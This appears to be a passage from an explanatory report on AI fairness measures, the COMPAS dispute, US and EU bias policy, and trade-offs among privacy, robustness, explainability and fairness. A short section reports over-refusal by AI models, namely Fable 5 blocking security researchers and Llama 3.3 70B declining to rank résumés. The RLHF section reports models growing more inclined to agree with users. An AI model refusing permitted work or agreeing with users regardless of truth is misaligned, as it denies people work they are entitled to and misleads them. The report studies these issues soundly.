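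The American changes have less to do with clarity. "Standards and innovation" does not indicate which risks the centre studies, and the consortium now has the task of promoting AI as well as evaluating it. A body with both tasks may be slower to publish results that discourage adoption. So far NIST has looked at more than attacks. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports on a meeting of more than 400 people in May, covers attacks on systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The agency plans to update its guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents and to clarify the duties of developers, deployers and users.

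## Fairness and its incompatible measures

People can usually agree on whether an injury or a break-in has happened, but often disagree about whether a system is unfair. Researchers have several measures of fairness, and in most real cases no system can satisfy all of them.

Hiding race or sex from a model doesn't solve the problem, because other data can reveal them (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016, *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*). For example, a postcode may reveal a person's race fairly well. Researchers therefore compare the results people get, whatever data the model uses.

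### Four measures

In the formulas below, Y = 1 if a person really has the property in question, such as being able to do a job, and Ŷ = 1 if the tool predicts that they do. A and B are two groups. P(Ŷ = 1 | A) is the share of group A that gets a positive prediction.

Demographic parity requires that share to be the same in both groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | B)

Demographic parity rests on the moral idea that groups should get jobs, loans or university places at equal rates. The four-fifths rule is a looser version. Hardt and colleagues object that an employer could satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully among the men and picking the women at random. If a larger share of one group's applicants is qualified, even a tool that made no mistakes would violate demographic parity.

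Equal error rates, which Hardt and colleagues call "equalized odds", require two equations to hold:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, B)

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, B)

Equalized odds requires that people who are alike in the relevant respect face the same risk of a mistake. A tool that makes no mistakes meets this requirement, but so does one that recommends everybody. Hardt and colleagues also propose a weaker version, "equal opportunity", which requires only that suitable people have the same chance of being recommended in both groups. They argue that such measures shift the burden of uncertainty from the disadvantaged group to the decision-maker, who then has a reason to collect better data.

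Calibration applies to tools that give a score S. For every value s of the score:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, B)

A score should mean the same thing whoever gets it, a property called calibration. If a risk score of 7 meant a 60% chance of reoffending in one group and 40% in the other, a judge would have a reason to treat two people with the same score differently. The equivalent for yes-or-no predictions is that the share of positive predictions that are right, called the positive predictive value (PPV), is the same in both groups: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, B). A calibrated score can still have unequal PPVs above a given cut-off, because the people above the cut-off may have higher scores in one group than in the other (Chouldechova, 2017, *Fair prediction with disparate impact*).

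Individual fairness ignores groups and compares people. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, define it for any two people x and y:

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

The distance d(x, y) measures how much the two people differ for the purpose of the task, on a scale from 0 to 1. Mx and My are their chances of each outcome, and D is the difference between those chances. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of an interview may differ by at most 10 percentage points. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) links this requirement to Aristotle's "justice as consistency", the principle of treating like cases alike. Gao and colleagues tested the simplest case, where d is 0, by giving language models applications that differed only in the name.

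Choosing d for everyone else is difficult. Someone has to decide, for instance, whether a year spent caring for a parent counts for as much as a year in an office. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that justifying the metric is one of the hardest parts of their approach. They expect a regulator or a civil rights organisation to propose one and the public to debate it. The formula therefore leaves most of the argument about fairness unsettled, but it makes the assumptions explicit.

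### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe, scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of people assessed there in 2013 and 2014 with their criminal records over the next two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts any score above 4 as "higher risk" and a new arrest as reoffending.

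| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Higher risk, among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Low risk, among those who reoffended (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those at higher risk (PPV) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the error rates that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe replied that the tool's predictions were about equally likely to be right for Black and white defendants, and other researchers found that the scores were calibrated. ProPublica was measuring fairness by equal error rates, while Northpointe was measuring it by equal predictive value.

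Differences in criminal record explain only part of the gap. Chouldechova found that, among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Adjusting for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge reduced this ratio to 1.7.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important mistake in the files ProPublica built to study two-year reoffending, so the exact percentages are less certain than they look. However, the conflict between the two measures does not depend on those percentages.

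### Chouldechova's identity

Suppose a tool assesses N people, of whom a share p will reoffend. FPR and FNR are its false positive and false negative rates.

1. The tool correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) people, because it misses a share FNR of the reoffenders.
2. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. If the PPV is 0.8, for example, there is one wrong flag for every four correct ones.
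3. The number of wrong flags is therefore pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
4. Dividing this by the (1 − p)N people who will not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the last two factors are the same for both. The first factor depends only on the base rate, so groups with different base rates must have different false positive rates, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly. The following example uses a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 for both groups.

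| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 160 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 40 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A court that wanted equal false positive rates would have to accept worse results on another measure. It could keep the PPV at 80% and lower group A's false positive rate to 5%, but the tool would miss 400 of that group's 500 reoffenders instead of 100. Or it could raise group B's rate to 20% by wrongly flagging another 120 people, which would help nobody and reduce group B's PPV to 50%. For COMPAS, Chouldechova calculated that matching white defendants' false positive rate while keeping PPV equal across the groups would mean missing about 70% of Black reoffenders.

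Better engineering would shrink the gap but not close it. If the PPV rose to 95% and the FNR fell to 5%, the false positive rate would be 5% in group A and 1.25% in group B, still a fourfold difference. That ratio comes from the odds of reoffending, which are 1 to 1 in group A and 1 to 4 in group B, and the tool does not affect it. The same is true of a human judge, because the derivation depends only on the numbers of right and wrong decisions. This is a trade-off in the strict sense, since only a tool with no wrong flags would avoid it.

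The identity accounts for only part of the gap in Broward County. With equal PPVs and false negative rates, the difference in base rates would have made the Black false positive rate about 1.6 times the white one. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones.

### The Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan theorem

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They set three conditions:

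- the scores are calibrated within each group
- people who have the property get the same average score in both groups
- people who lack the property get the same average score in both groups

A scoring method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the two groups have equal base rates.

The example above shows why. Let y be the average score of people who will reoffend and x the average score of everyone else, and suppose that each is the same in both groups. Calibration requires the scores in each group to add up to its number of reoffenders, so 500x + 500y = 500 in group A and 800x + 200y = 200 in group B. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and would have many solutions. The simplest is to give everyone the base rate as their score, which meets all three conditions but does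 not tell people apart.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a method can nearly meet all three conditions only if its predictions are close to perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal. Demographic parity also conflicts with calibration, because calibrated scores would have to average 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B. Individual fairness leads to demographic parity only when the two groups as a whole are close together under the chosen metric.

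### Choosing a measure

One reply to these results is that a tool doesn't need to satisfy every fairness measure, because the harm from each kind of error depends on how people use the tool. In Chouldechova's sentencing example, a court gives 12 months to defendants whom the tool flags and 3 months to the rest. Among people who will not reoffend, the average sentence then differs between groups by 9 months multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With the COMPAS rates, that is almost two months more for Black defendants, so equal false positive rates seem very important. If the court offered drug treatment to those flagged, a false positive would harm the defendant much less, and missing someone who needed help would matter more.

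In hiring, the main harm is to suitable people whom the tool rejects (false negatives). *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) describes equal opportunity as a meaningful guarantee where false negatives are the greater worry, which makes it a natural choice for hiring. But employers' records contain almost no information about false negatives, whereas anyone can check demographic parity from the decisions alone. This gives the four-fifths rule a practical advantage, even though it ignores who was suitable.

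This reply is less convincing when both errors are serious. Detaining someone who would have stayed out of trouble is a grave harm, and so is releasing someone who goes on to attack a stranger. Chouldechova cites estimates that a false negative costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as a false positive. Because that range is so wide, the choice of measure depends heavily on value judgements.

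### Where base rates come from

Another reply is that the base rates may be wrong or unjust. COMPAS's makers and critics both used arrests as a stand-in for crimes, but many offenders are never caught. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015 in which police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes.

Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 people in each of two groups reoffend, and that police catch 300 of them in one group and 200 in the other. The recorded base rates are 30% and 20%, although the true rate is 40% in both groups. A tool calibrated to these records will give higher scores to the group that police watch more closely, and anyone who checks its fairness against the same records will miss the error. Nobody can tell from the Broward County data how much of the 12-point difference in base rates came from policing.

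A base rate can also be accurate and still result from injustice. If one group has fewer qualified applicants because its schools are worse, an employer who relies on the base rate passes that disadvantage on. Hardt and colleagues proved that two situations can have identical statistics on predictions, outcomes and group membership but different causes. People may reasonably call one fair and the other unfair, so someone has to investigate why the base rates differ. The remedy also depends on the cause, because better data can correct a measurement error but bad schools have to be addressed outside the tool.

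### Bias in NIST's framework and EU law

NIST, whose framework is under revision, uses "bias" more broadly than any of these formulas. It has three categories:

- **Systemic bias** is present in data, in organisations' practices and in society. Arrest records that reflect heavier policing are an example.
- **Computational and statistical bias** often comes from unrepresentative samples, as when a developer trains speech recognition on too few regional accents.
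- **Human-cognitive bias** affects how people use a system's output or fill in missing information. A recruiter might trust a score more when it confirms a first impression.

All three kinds of bias can occur without prejudice or intent to discriminate. NIST calls the attribute "fair – with harmful bias managed", which implies that some bias is harmless and that organisations should control the rest even if they cannot eliminate it. NIST also warns that a system with little harmful bias may still be unfair, but it does not choose between the measures of fairness.

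EU non-discrimination law applies whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral-looking rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Neither requires intent. The directives set no numerical threshold, so an employer cannot use a formula to prove compliance.

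Accurate statistics are not always a defence either. In the *Test-Achats* case of 2011, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums on the basis of accurate actuarial data. EU law requires premiums that ignore sex, even though such premiums are less well calibrated if men and women have different accident rates.

### The US "Unbiased AI Principles"

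In US federal purchasing, "unbiased" has a different meaning. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, requires agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritises accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that it does not manipulate answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

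The order argues that social agendas make a model less accurate, and that the government should not spend money on such models even though it should hesitate to regulate the private market. It gives three examples. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers in images. Another refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of other races. A third said that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The images are the best evidence of inaccuracy because they were plainly false, whereas the third answer is more a poor moral judgement than a factual error.

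The order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that DEI brings into AI, while NIST tells organisations to manage systemic and human-cognitive bias. An official could object to a model that explains how policing affects arrest records, although the truth-seeking principle would seem to require that explanation if the evidence supports it. The two documents overlap, since the order also condemns discrimination by race or sex.

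Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), turned the principles into purchasing rules in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model, system or data, user guidance, and a way to report violations. For some uses they can also ask for the model's standing instructions and the results of bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics. They should avoid demanding trade secrets such as model weights. The memo omits "such as DEI" when it restates the second principle, which makes the rule more even-handed on paper. It does not apply to national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

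This flexibility is practical because agencies often buy models through resellers, who may know little about how the developer trained them. The order itself also directed OMB to allow for technical limits and avoid being too prescriptive.

In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) supports the aim of unbiased AI but argues that the memo does too little to achieve it. Vendors supply their own test results, and the memo does not require independent testing. Agencies have to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", although most major developers already had contracts. Hickok's organisation and others complained to OMB that xAI's Grok had produced claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and Holocaust denial talking points, but the government kept expanding its use. A neutrality rule has little force if the government will not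 act on examples like these.

Some of Hickok's other criticisms are weaker. Hickok says complaints go to the vendor, but the memo also requires agencies to set up a process for their own staff to report violations, though members of the public have no such route. Hickok also argues that language models have no mechanism to establish facts. That is too strong, because a model that searches for sources and cites them lets users check its answers, and the memo allows agencies to ask about such features.

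Agencies have since taken different approaches. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The clause became mandatory in its final form on 19 October 2026. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that the final version drops the list of principles and asks for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity, but still lets the government check models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that this phrase could mean very different things to different people. The Pentagon, by contrast, told its buyers on 20 October that compliance with the White House directives was mandatory and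 gave them template contract wording (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

### One model, several verdicts

Suppose an employer uses a language model to screen 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 300 people in each group are suitable. The model gives accurate, even-handed answers about politics and history, but it marks applicants down for career breaks, which more of the women have taken. It recommends 300 men, of whom 240 are suitable, and 150 women, of whom 120 are suitable.

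| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Equal predictive value | Passes, at 80% for both groups |
| Equal opportunity | Fails, because it misses 20% of suitable men and 60% of suitable women |
| Four-fifths rule | Fails, because it recommends women at half the rate of men |
| EU non-discrimination law | Fails unless the employer can justify the penalty for career breaks |
| NIST's "harmful bias managed" | Fails unless the employer finds the bias and deals with it |
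| Unbiased AI Principles | Probably passes, because nobody built in an ideological judgement |

The base rates are equal here, so the employer cannot blame the impossibility results. A better model could pass every test in the table.

The image generator described in Trump's order has the opposite problem. Its pictures of popes and Vikings might satisfy demographic parity, because they show people of different races in similar numbers, but they violate the order's truth-seeking principle.

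A US agency that used the screening model would have to ask its vendor about ideological bias, but might face fewer questions about the suitable women the model rejected. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate applicants probably falls outside the category that requires stricter risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The women could still sue under employment discrimination law if they found out why the model had rejected them.

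## Trade-offs measured between fairness, accuracy, robustness and privacy

Conflicts among fairness measures follow from arithmetic, but conflicts between other attributes depend on how developers train their models, so researchers have to measure them. They usually train one model normally and another with some protection added, then compare the two. The best-known experiments date from 2018 to 2021 and used models far smaller than today's, so their exact figures are out of date, but the mechanisms behind them are still worth understanding.

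### Privacy and fairness

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect a trained model. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets d and d′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

P(M(d) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(d′) ∈ S) + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, because someone who studies the finished model learns less about whether a particular record was in the data. The term δ is a small allowance for exceptions, such as one in a million.

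In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient, a list of numbers that indicates how to adjust the model to reduce its error on that example. The training program averages the gradients of a batch of examples and adjusts the model accordingly. The private version adds two steps:

1. **Clipping:** the program shortens any gradient longer than a fixed limit, so no single example can have a large effect.
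2. **Noise:** the program adds random numbers to the total, which hide what remains of each example's effect.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, found that differentially private training reduces accuracy most for small groups. They trained models to recognise handwritten digits after cutting the number of 8s to 500, while the other digits kept about 6,000 examples each. The model trained without privacy classified 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s correctly, while the private model classified 77% of 8s and 98% of 2s correctly. With gradient clipping alone or added noise alone, accuracy on the 8s was 93%, so most of the loss came from combining the two.

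A batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s. The model was bad at them, so their gradients were long and clipping shortened them the most. Late in private training, the average gradient was about 110 long for the 8s and 11 for the common digits. Clipping to the limit of 1 removes 99% of a gradient of 110 and 91% of a gradient of 11. The noise added for privacy then outweighed the two or three 8s, but not the nearly 30 examples of each common digit. Longer training did not close the gap. Larger batches narrowed it but weakened the privacy guarantee, which was already loose. With ε at 6.23, one record could in the worst case change the probability of a result by a factor of about 500.

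A gender classifier trained on 29,500 lighter-skinned and 500 darker-skinned faces also lost more accuracy on the darker-skinned ones when Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov made it private. A classifier of positive and negative tweets lost more accuracy on the 1,000 tweets in African-American English than on the 60,000 in standard American English. The tweet result is weaker evidence because the researchers, to speed up training, had added an emoji that indicated both the answer and the group to about 90% of the tweets. The experiment therefore tested how a private model learns rare signals more than how it handles dialect. Group size does not fully explain the losses, since a private classifier of wildlife photos did well on reptiles, which were relatively rare.

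Researchers soon looked for ways to prevent the gap, for example in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020). *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2024) uses a measure from Esipova and colleagues, which compares how much accuracy each group loses when private training replaces ordinary training. In the digit experiment, the 8s lost 20 points and the 2s lost 1, a gap of 19 points. This measure isolates the effect of privacy, but it ignores any gap that already existed under ordinary training. A model with 90% accuracy for one group and 70% for another gets a perfect score if private training lowers both by 5 points.

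Small groups also have the most to gain from privacy. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov cite research in which attacks that exploit leaks of training data disproportionately affected underrepresented groups. A developer who drops differential privacy to keep a model accurate for a minority may therefore expose that group's data.

### Robustness and accuracy

An attacker can often make an image classifier fail by changing the picture so slightly that people do not notice. The main defence is adversarial training. For each training image, the program searches for the small change that most increases the model's error, then trains the model on the changed image.

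In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) measured how much accuracy is lost by training models to resist attacks. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photos in ten classes. The left column gives the most an attacker may change each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Allowed change | Normal photos, ordinary training | Normal photos, adversarial training | Attacked photos, ordinary training | Attacked photos, adversarial training |
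|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.2% | 89.6% | 1.0% | 69.9% |
| 4 | 92.2% | 86.5% | 0.1% | 57.8% |
| 8 | 92.2% | 79.6% | 0.0% | 41.9% |

How much adversarial training reduces ordinary accuracy depends on the task. On handwritten digits, training against the weakest attack of this type raised accuracy under attack from 29% to 95% and left ordinary accuracy at just over 99%.

Tsipras and colleagues also built a simple mathematical model in which the conflict is unavoidable. A classifier sorts cases into two classes using one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature indicates the right class 95% of the time, and a small change cannot reverse it. Each weak feature is barely better than chance, but if 10,000 of them are each right 51.2% of the time, their average is right 99.9% of the time. However, an attacker who shifts every weak feature slightly can make the average wrong 99.9% of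 the time.

We can treat the average of the weak features as always right before an attack and always wrong after it, and let q be the share of cases in which the classifier follows the weak features when they conflict with the strong one.

1. Without an attack, the features agree in 95% of cases and the classifier is right. In the other 5% only the weak features are right, so ordinary accuracy is 0.95 + 0.05q.
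2. Under attack, only the strong feature is right in 95% of cases, and the classifier gets a share 1 − q of these right. In the other 5% all the features are wrong. Accuracy under attack is therefore 0.95(1 − q).

| q | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 96% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 99% | 19% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% |

Each point of ordinary accuracy gained above 95% lowers accuracy under attack by 19 points. The classifier cannot avoid this by detecting attacks, because an attacked case looks exactly like an ordinary case in which the strong feature is wrong. Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can beat these figures. More data would not help, because the weak features really are informative.

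The proof shows that such a conflict can exist, but not that photos have this structure. People recognise most photos despite small changes, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust may be possible. With little training data, adversarial training even improved ordinary accuracy in some of the experiments. According to *Implementing Responsible AI* (2023), accuracy and robustness also tend to rise together when "robustness" means tolerance of wrong labels in the training data.

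More recent theory treats accuracy on altered inputs as depending on both ordinary accuracy and stability. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) explains that if a model is very unstable, raising its ordinary accuracy can lower its accuracy on altered inputs. For example, if noise reverses 60% of a two-class model's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, a model that is 90% accurate without noise falls to 42%, while one that is 95% accurate falls to 41%. The developer of such a model needs a more stable design before more training is worthwhile.

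### Robustness and fairness

Adversarial training also affects some classes much more than others. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared error rates by class on CIFAR-10. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 8, which was enough to make the ordinary model wrong every time.

| Class | Error on normal photos, ordinary training | Error on normal photos, adversarial training | Error on attacked photos, adversarial training |
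|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

The model lost the most accuracy on cats and gained the least protection for them. Every class had the same number of photos, so a shortage of cat photos was not the cause. However, errors on normal photos roughly tripled for both cats and cars, so adversarial training might simply make the model worse overall and magnify existing differences between classes.

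Xu and colleagues tested this idea with a mathematical example of two classes, one more spread out and therefore harder to classify. If their centres are at −2 and 2 on a line, with standard deviations of 1 for the easy class and 2 for the hard one, the best ordinary boundary is at −0.34 and gives error rates of 4.8% and 12.1%. Adversarial training against shifts of up to 0.5 has the same effect as moving the centres to −1.5 and 1.5. The easy class is denser where the two overlap, so moving the boundary towards the hard class, to −0.08, minimises total errors under these shifts. On unaltered data, the easy class's error then falls to 2.8% and the hard class's rises to 14.9%. Adversarial training therefore widens the gap between the classes from about 7 points to 12, while the average error hardly changes, from 8.5% to 8.8%.

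Part of the harm that adversarial training does to the worst-performing classes is avoidable. Xu and colleagues repeatedly checked which classes had the highest error during training, gave errors on those classes more weight and trained them against larger changes to the images. On CIFAR-10, one version cut the worst class's error from 33.8% to 26.8% on normal photos and from 82.7% to 69.5% on attacked ones, while average error on normal photos rose from 15.5% to 17.0%. On photos of house numbers, the same version lowered all three error rates. Standard adversarial training was therefore not on the Pareto frontier for that task, and the apparent trade-off came from a poor method.

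*Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) reported further gains, but *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023) still described the results as unsatisfactory. All of this work concerns classes of images, not groups of people. Xu and colleagues suggest that a face recognition system could protect some ethnic groups less well than others, but their experiments do not test this. It is plausible if those groups' faces are harder for the system to classify.

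### Explanations and privacy

Explaining a model's decision can help the person affected, but it can also help an attacker find out whose data trained the model. In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has a person's record and tries to determine whether it was in the training data. If that data came from psychiatric hospital patients, learning that the record was included reveals that the person was a patient.

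*On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) studies explanations that score each input's influence on the result. Training usually pushes the boundary between classes away from the training records, so small changes to those records make little difference to the result, and their influence scores are small and similar. The attacker therefore guesses that a record was in the training data if its scores vary little. Half of the tested records were in the training data, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

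The attack worked on models trained on shopping records and on Texas hospital stays. Both models had overfitted, meaning they had learned details of the training data that did not apply to new cases. The hospital model was right on 98% of its training records but only 52% of new ones. The attack did no better than guessing on census data and on records of diabetic patients, where the models did almost equally well on training records and new ones. It also failed on photos, despite severe overfitting, because the influence numbers varied so much from one photo to another.

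Better training can therefore reduce the leak without any loss of explanation. Changing the explanation can also help. SmoothGrad, which averages the influence numbers over many noisy copies of the input, resisted the attack. Shokri and colleagues attribute this to the copies being unlike real data, but that difference can also make the explanation less faithful to the model. Explanations that cite the most influential training records are a much greater privacy risk. An attacker could sometimes use them to reconstruct almost the whole training set, and members of minorities were at particular risk because unusual records have more influence.

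Explanations are easily blamed for leaks that would happen without them. When Shokri and colleagues' attackers knew the size of the model's error on a record, the explanation gave them no further advantage. In *SoK*, a review of 25 studies, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) therefore recommend comparing the same attack with and without the explanation. One explanation-based attack on image classifiers looked very successful, but a version without explanations also beat older methods by a wide margin.

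The review concludes that no type of explanation is always unsafe and no defence always works. One attack used counterfactuals, explanations that show the smallest change that would reverse a decision. In its best case, it identified 5.1% of the people in the training data and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. At those rates, 84% of its flags would be correct if half of the people tested were in the data, but only 5% would be correct if one in 100 were. In several tests on two other datasets, the attack performed close to random guessing.

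*DeepLeak* (2026) found up to 74.9% more leakage from model explanations than earlier attacks had, according to Oksuz and colleagues, but its countermeasures reduced leakage by 46.5% to 95% and made the explanations at most 3.3% less useful on average. Switching explanations off does not remove all of the leakage, because attackers can sometimes reconstruct an explanation from the model's predictions. Using a simple model that people can read directly does not remove it all either. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a study in which membership attacks succeeded more often against such models than against opaque ones.

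### Preference training in language models

Developers can change many attributes of a language model at once by training it on people's preferences, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train the model to imitate preferred answers, then train it on pairs of better and worse answers. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) applied this method to four small models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters, using about 100,000 examples from a public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. The table gives the average relative change in each score.

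| Attribute | What the test measured | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Failure to recognise that an act is wrong | 31% better |
| Toxicity | The worst of five continuations of a provocative text | No clear change |
| Privacy | Revealing personal data after a request to keep it secret | 12% worse |
| Truthfulness | Right answers to 817 multiple-choice questions | 25% worse |
| Stereotypes | Agreement with 1,152 prejudiced statements | 150% worse |

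Li and colleagues suggest that the training made the models more inclined to agree with users. This may also explain part of the improvement in ethics. The stereotype test measured how often a model said "yes" to a prejudiced statement. In the ethics test, models had to say whether each of 983 acts was against human morality. All of the acts were wrong, so "yes" was always the right answer. A model that said "yes" more often would therefore do worse on stereotypes and better on ethics, even if its understanding of both stayed the same.

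The experiment shows that general preference training does not automatically improve every attribute, so developers have to test each one. It does not establish a strict trade-off, because the training data were not designed to improve truthfulness or privacy, and better data might improve every score. Li and colleagues propose a method for finding and removing the most harmful training examples. They expected larger models to behave similarly but did not test any, and their models are far weaker than those now in use.

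### Refusals of harmless requests

A safety test with only harmful requests has the same weakness as the ethics test, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. A test can detect over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, only if it includes harmless requests.

The safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 over-refused, which hindered security researchers. If Anthropic is right that Fable 5.2 is as well protected while blocking far fewer requests, at least some of those refusals were unnecessary. Llama 3.3 70B's reluctance to choose between unequal résumés was also over-refusal. It protected the model from accusations of bias but made it less useful to an employer.

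An average refusal rate can also hide differences between groups. Suppose people send 10,000 harmless messages, 500 of them in a minority dialect, and a filter blocks 1% of those in the standard language and 10% of those in the dialect. The average is about 1.5%, which looks acceptable even though dialect speakers' messages are ten times as likely to be blocked. This could happen if the filter's training data contained few harmless messages in the dialect. Making the filter stricter for everyone would probably stop more abuse but also block more harmless messages in the dialect, so safety and fairness would conflict until the developer collected better data.

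### Fairness at almost no cost

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, give the best evidence that such conflicts can be small in practice. They studied four programmes that could help only a limited number of people or projects:

- mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of going to jail in Johnson County, Kansas
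- safety inspections of rented housing in San José, California
- support for 10,000 school students at risk of dropping out in El Salvador
- advice for 1,000 fundraising appeals by teachers on the website DonorsChoose

Rodolfa and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of people selected who really had the problem. They measured fairness by equal opportunity, which requires that people in need have the same chance of selection whatever their group. With the unadjusted models, that chance was about 50% higher for white people in the jail programme, and the disparity for students was as large as 250%. The researchers then set a separate cut-off score for each group, chosen on earlier data to equalise those chances, and tested the cut-offs on later data. The disparities shrank substantially, and accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every programme.

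Accuracy probably fell only slightly because the adjustment swaps people near the cut-off, who have similar scores. Suppose a programme has 500 places and gives 50 of them to people who each have a 47% chance of needing help, instead of people who each have a 50% chance. It will reach 1.5 fewer people in need on average, which lowers accuracy by 0.3 percentage points.

This finding does not refute the theory of trade-offs, since the trade-off was small but still present. It also covers only one measure of fairness and only programmes that offer help. Cut-offs that differ by group are not always legal. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from using different cut-offs for different races or sexes on employment tests, so a hiring tool in the United States could not copy the method directly.

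### Trustworthiness as invariance

*Position* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) offers a single explanation for all these conflicts. It describes each attribute as a demand for invariance, meaning that one thing should stay the same when another changes.

| Attribute | What changes | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | A person's sex, race or other protected characteristic | The prediction, or its error rates |
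| Privacy | One person's record in the training data | The trained model's behaviour, approximately |
| Robustness | The setting, such as a different hospital | The model's performance |
| Explainability | Irrelevant details of the case | The prediction, which should still respond to relevant details |

Accuracy can conflict with fairness because any information that helps predict the outcome can make a model more accurate. If a postcode predicts loan defaults and also reveals race, using it makes a bank's predictions more accurate but less fair. Binkyte and colleagues argue that such conflicts are unavoidable when developers suppress every statistical link of a given kind, but that developers who know what causes what can suppress only the harmful links.

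They illustrate this with 6,000 simulated patients and a model that predicts who will return to hospital within 30 days. Age affects the outcome through laboratory results, which they consider legitimate, and through insurance type, which they consider unfair. Each hospital also leaves traces in its data that have no effect on patients. A standard fairness method weakened both of age's routes to the outcome and reduced accuracy. A causal model that used only laboratory results and the hospital's identity performed best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability. A method with partial causal knowledge, trained on data from several simulated hospitals, performed best on robustness.

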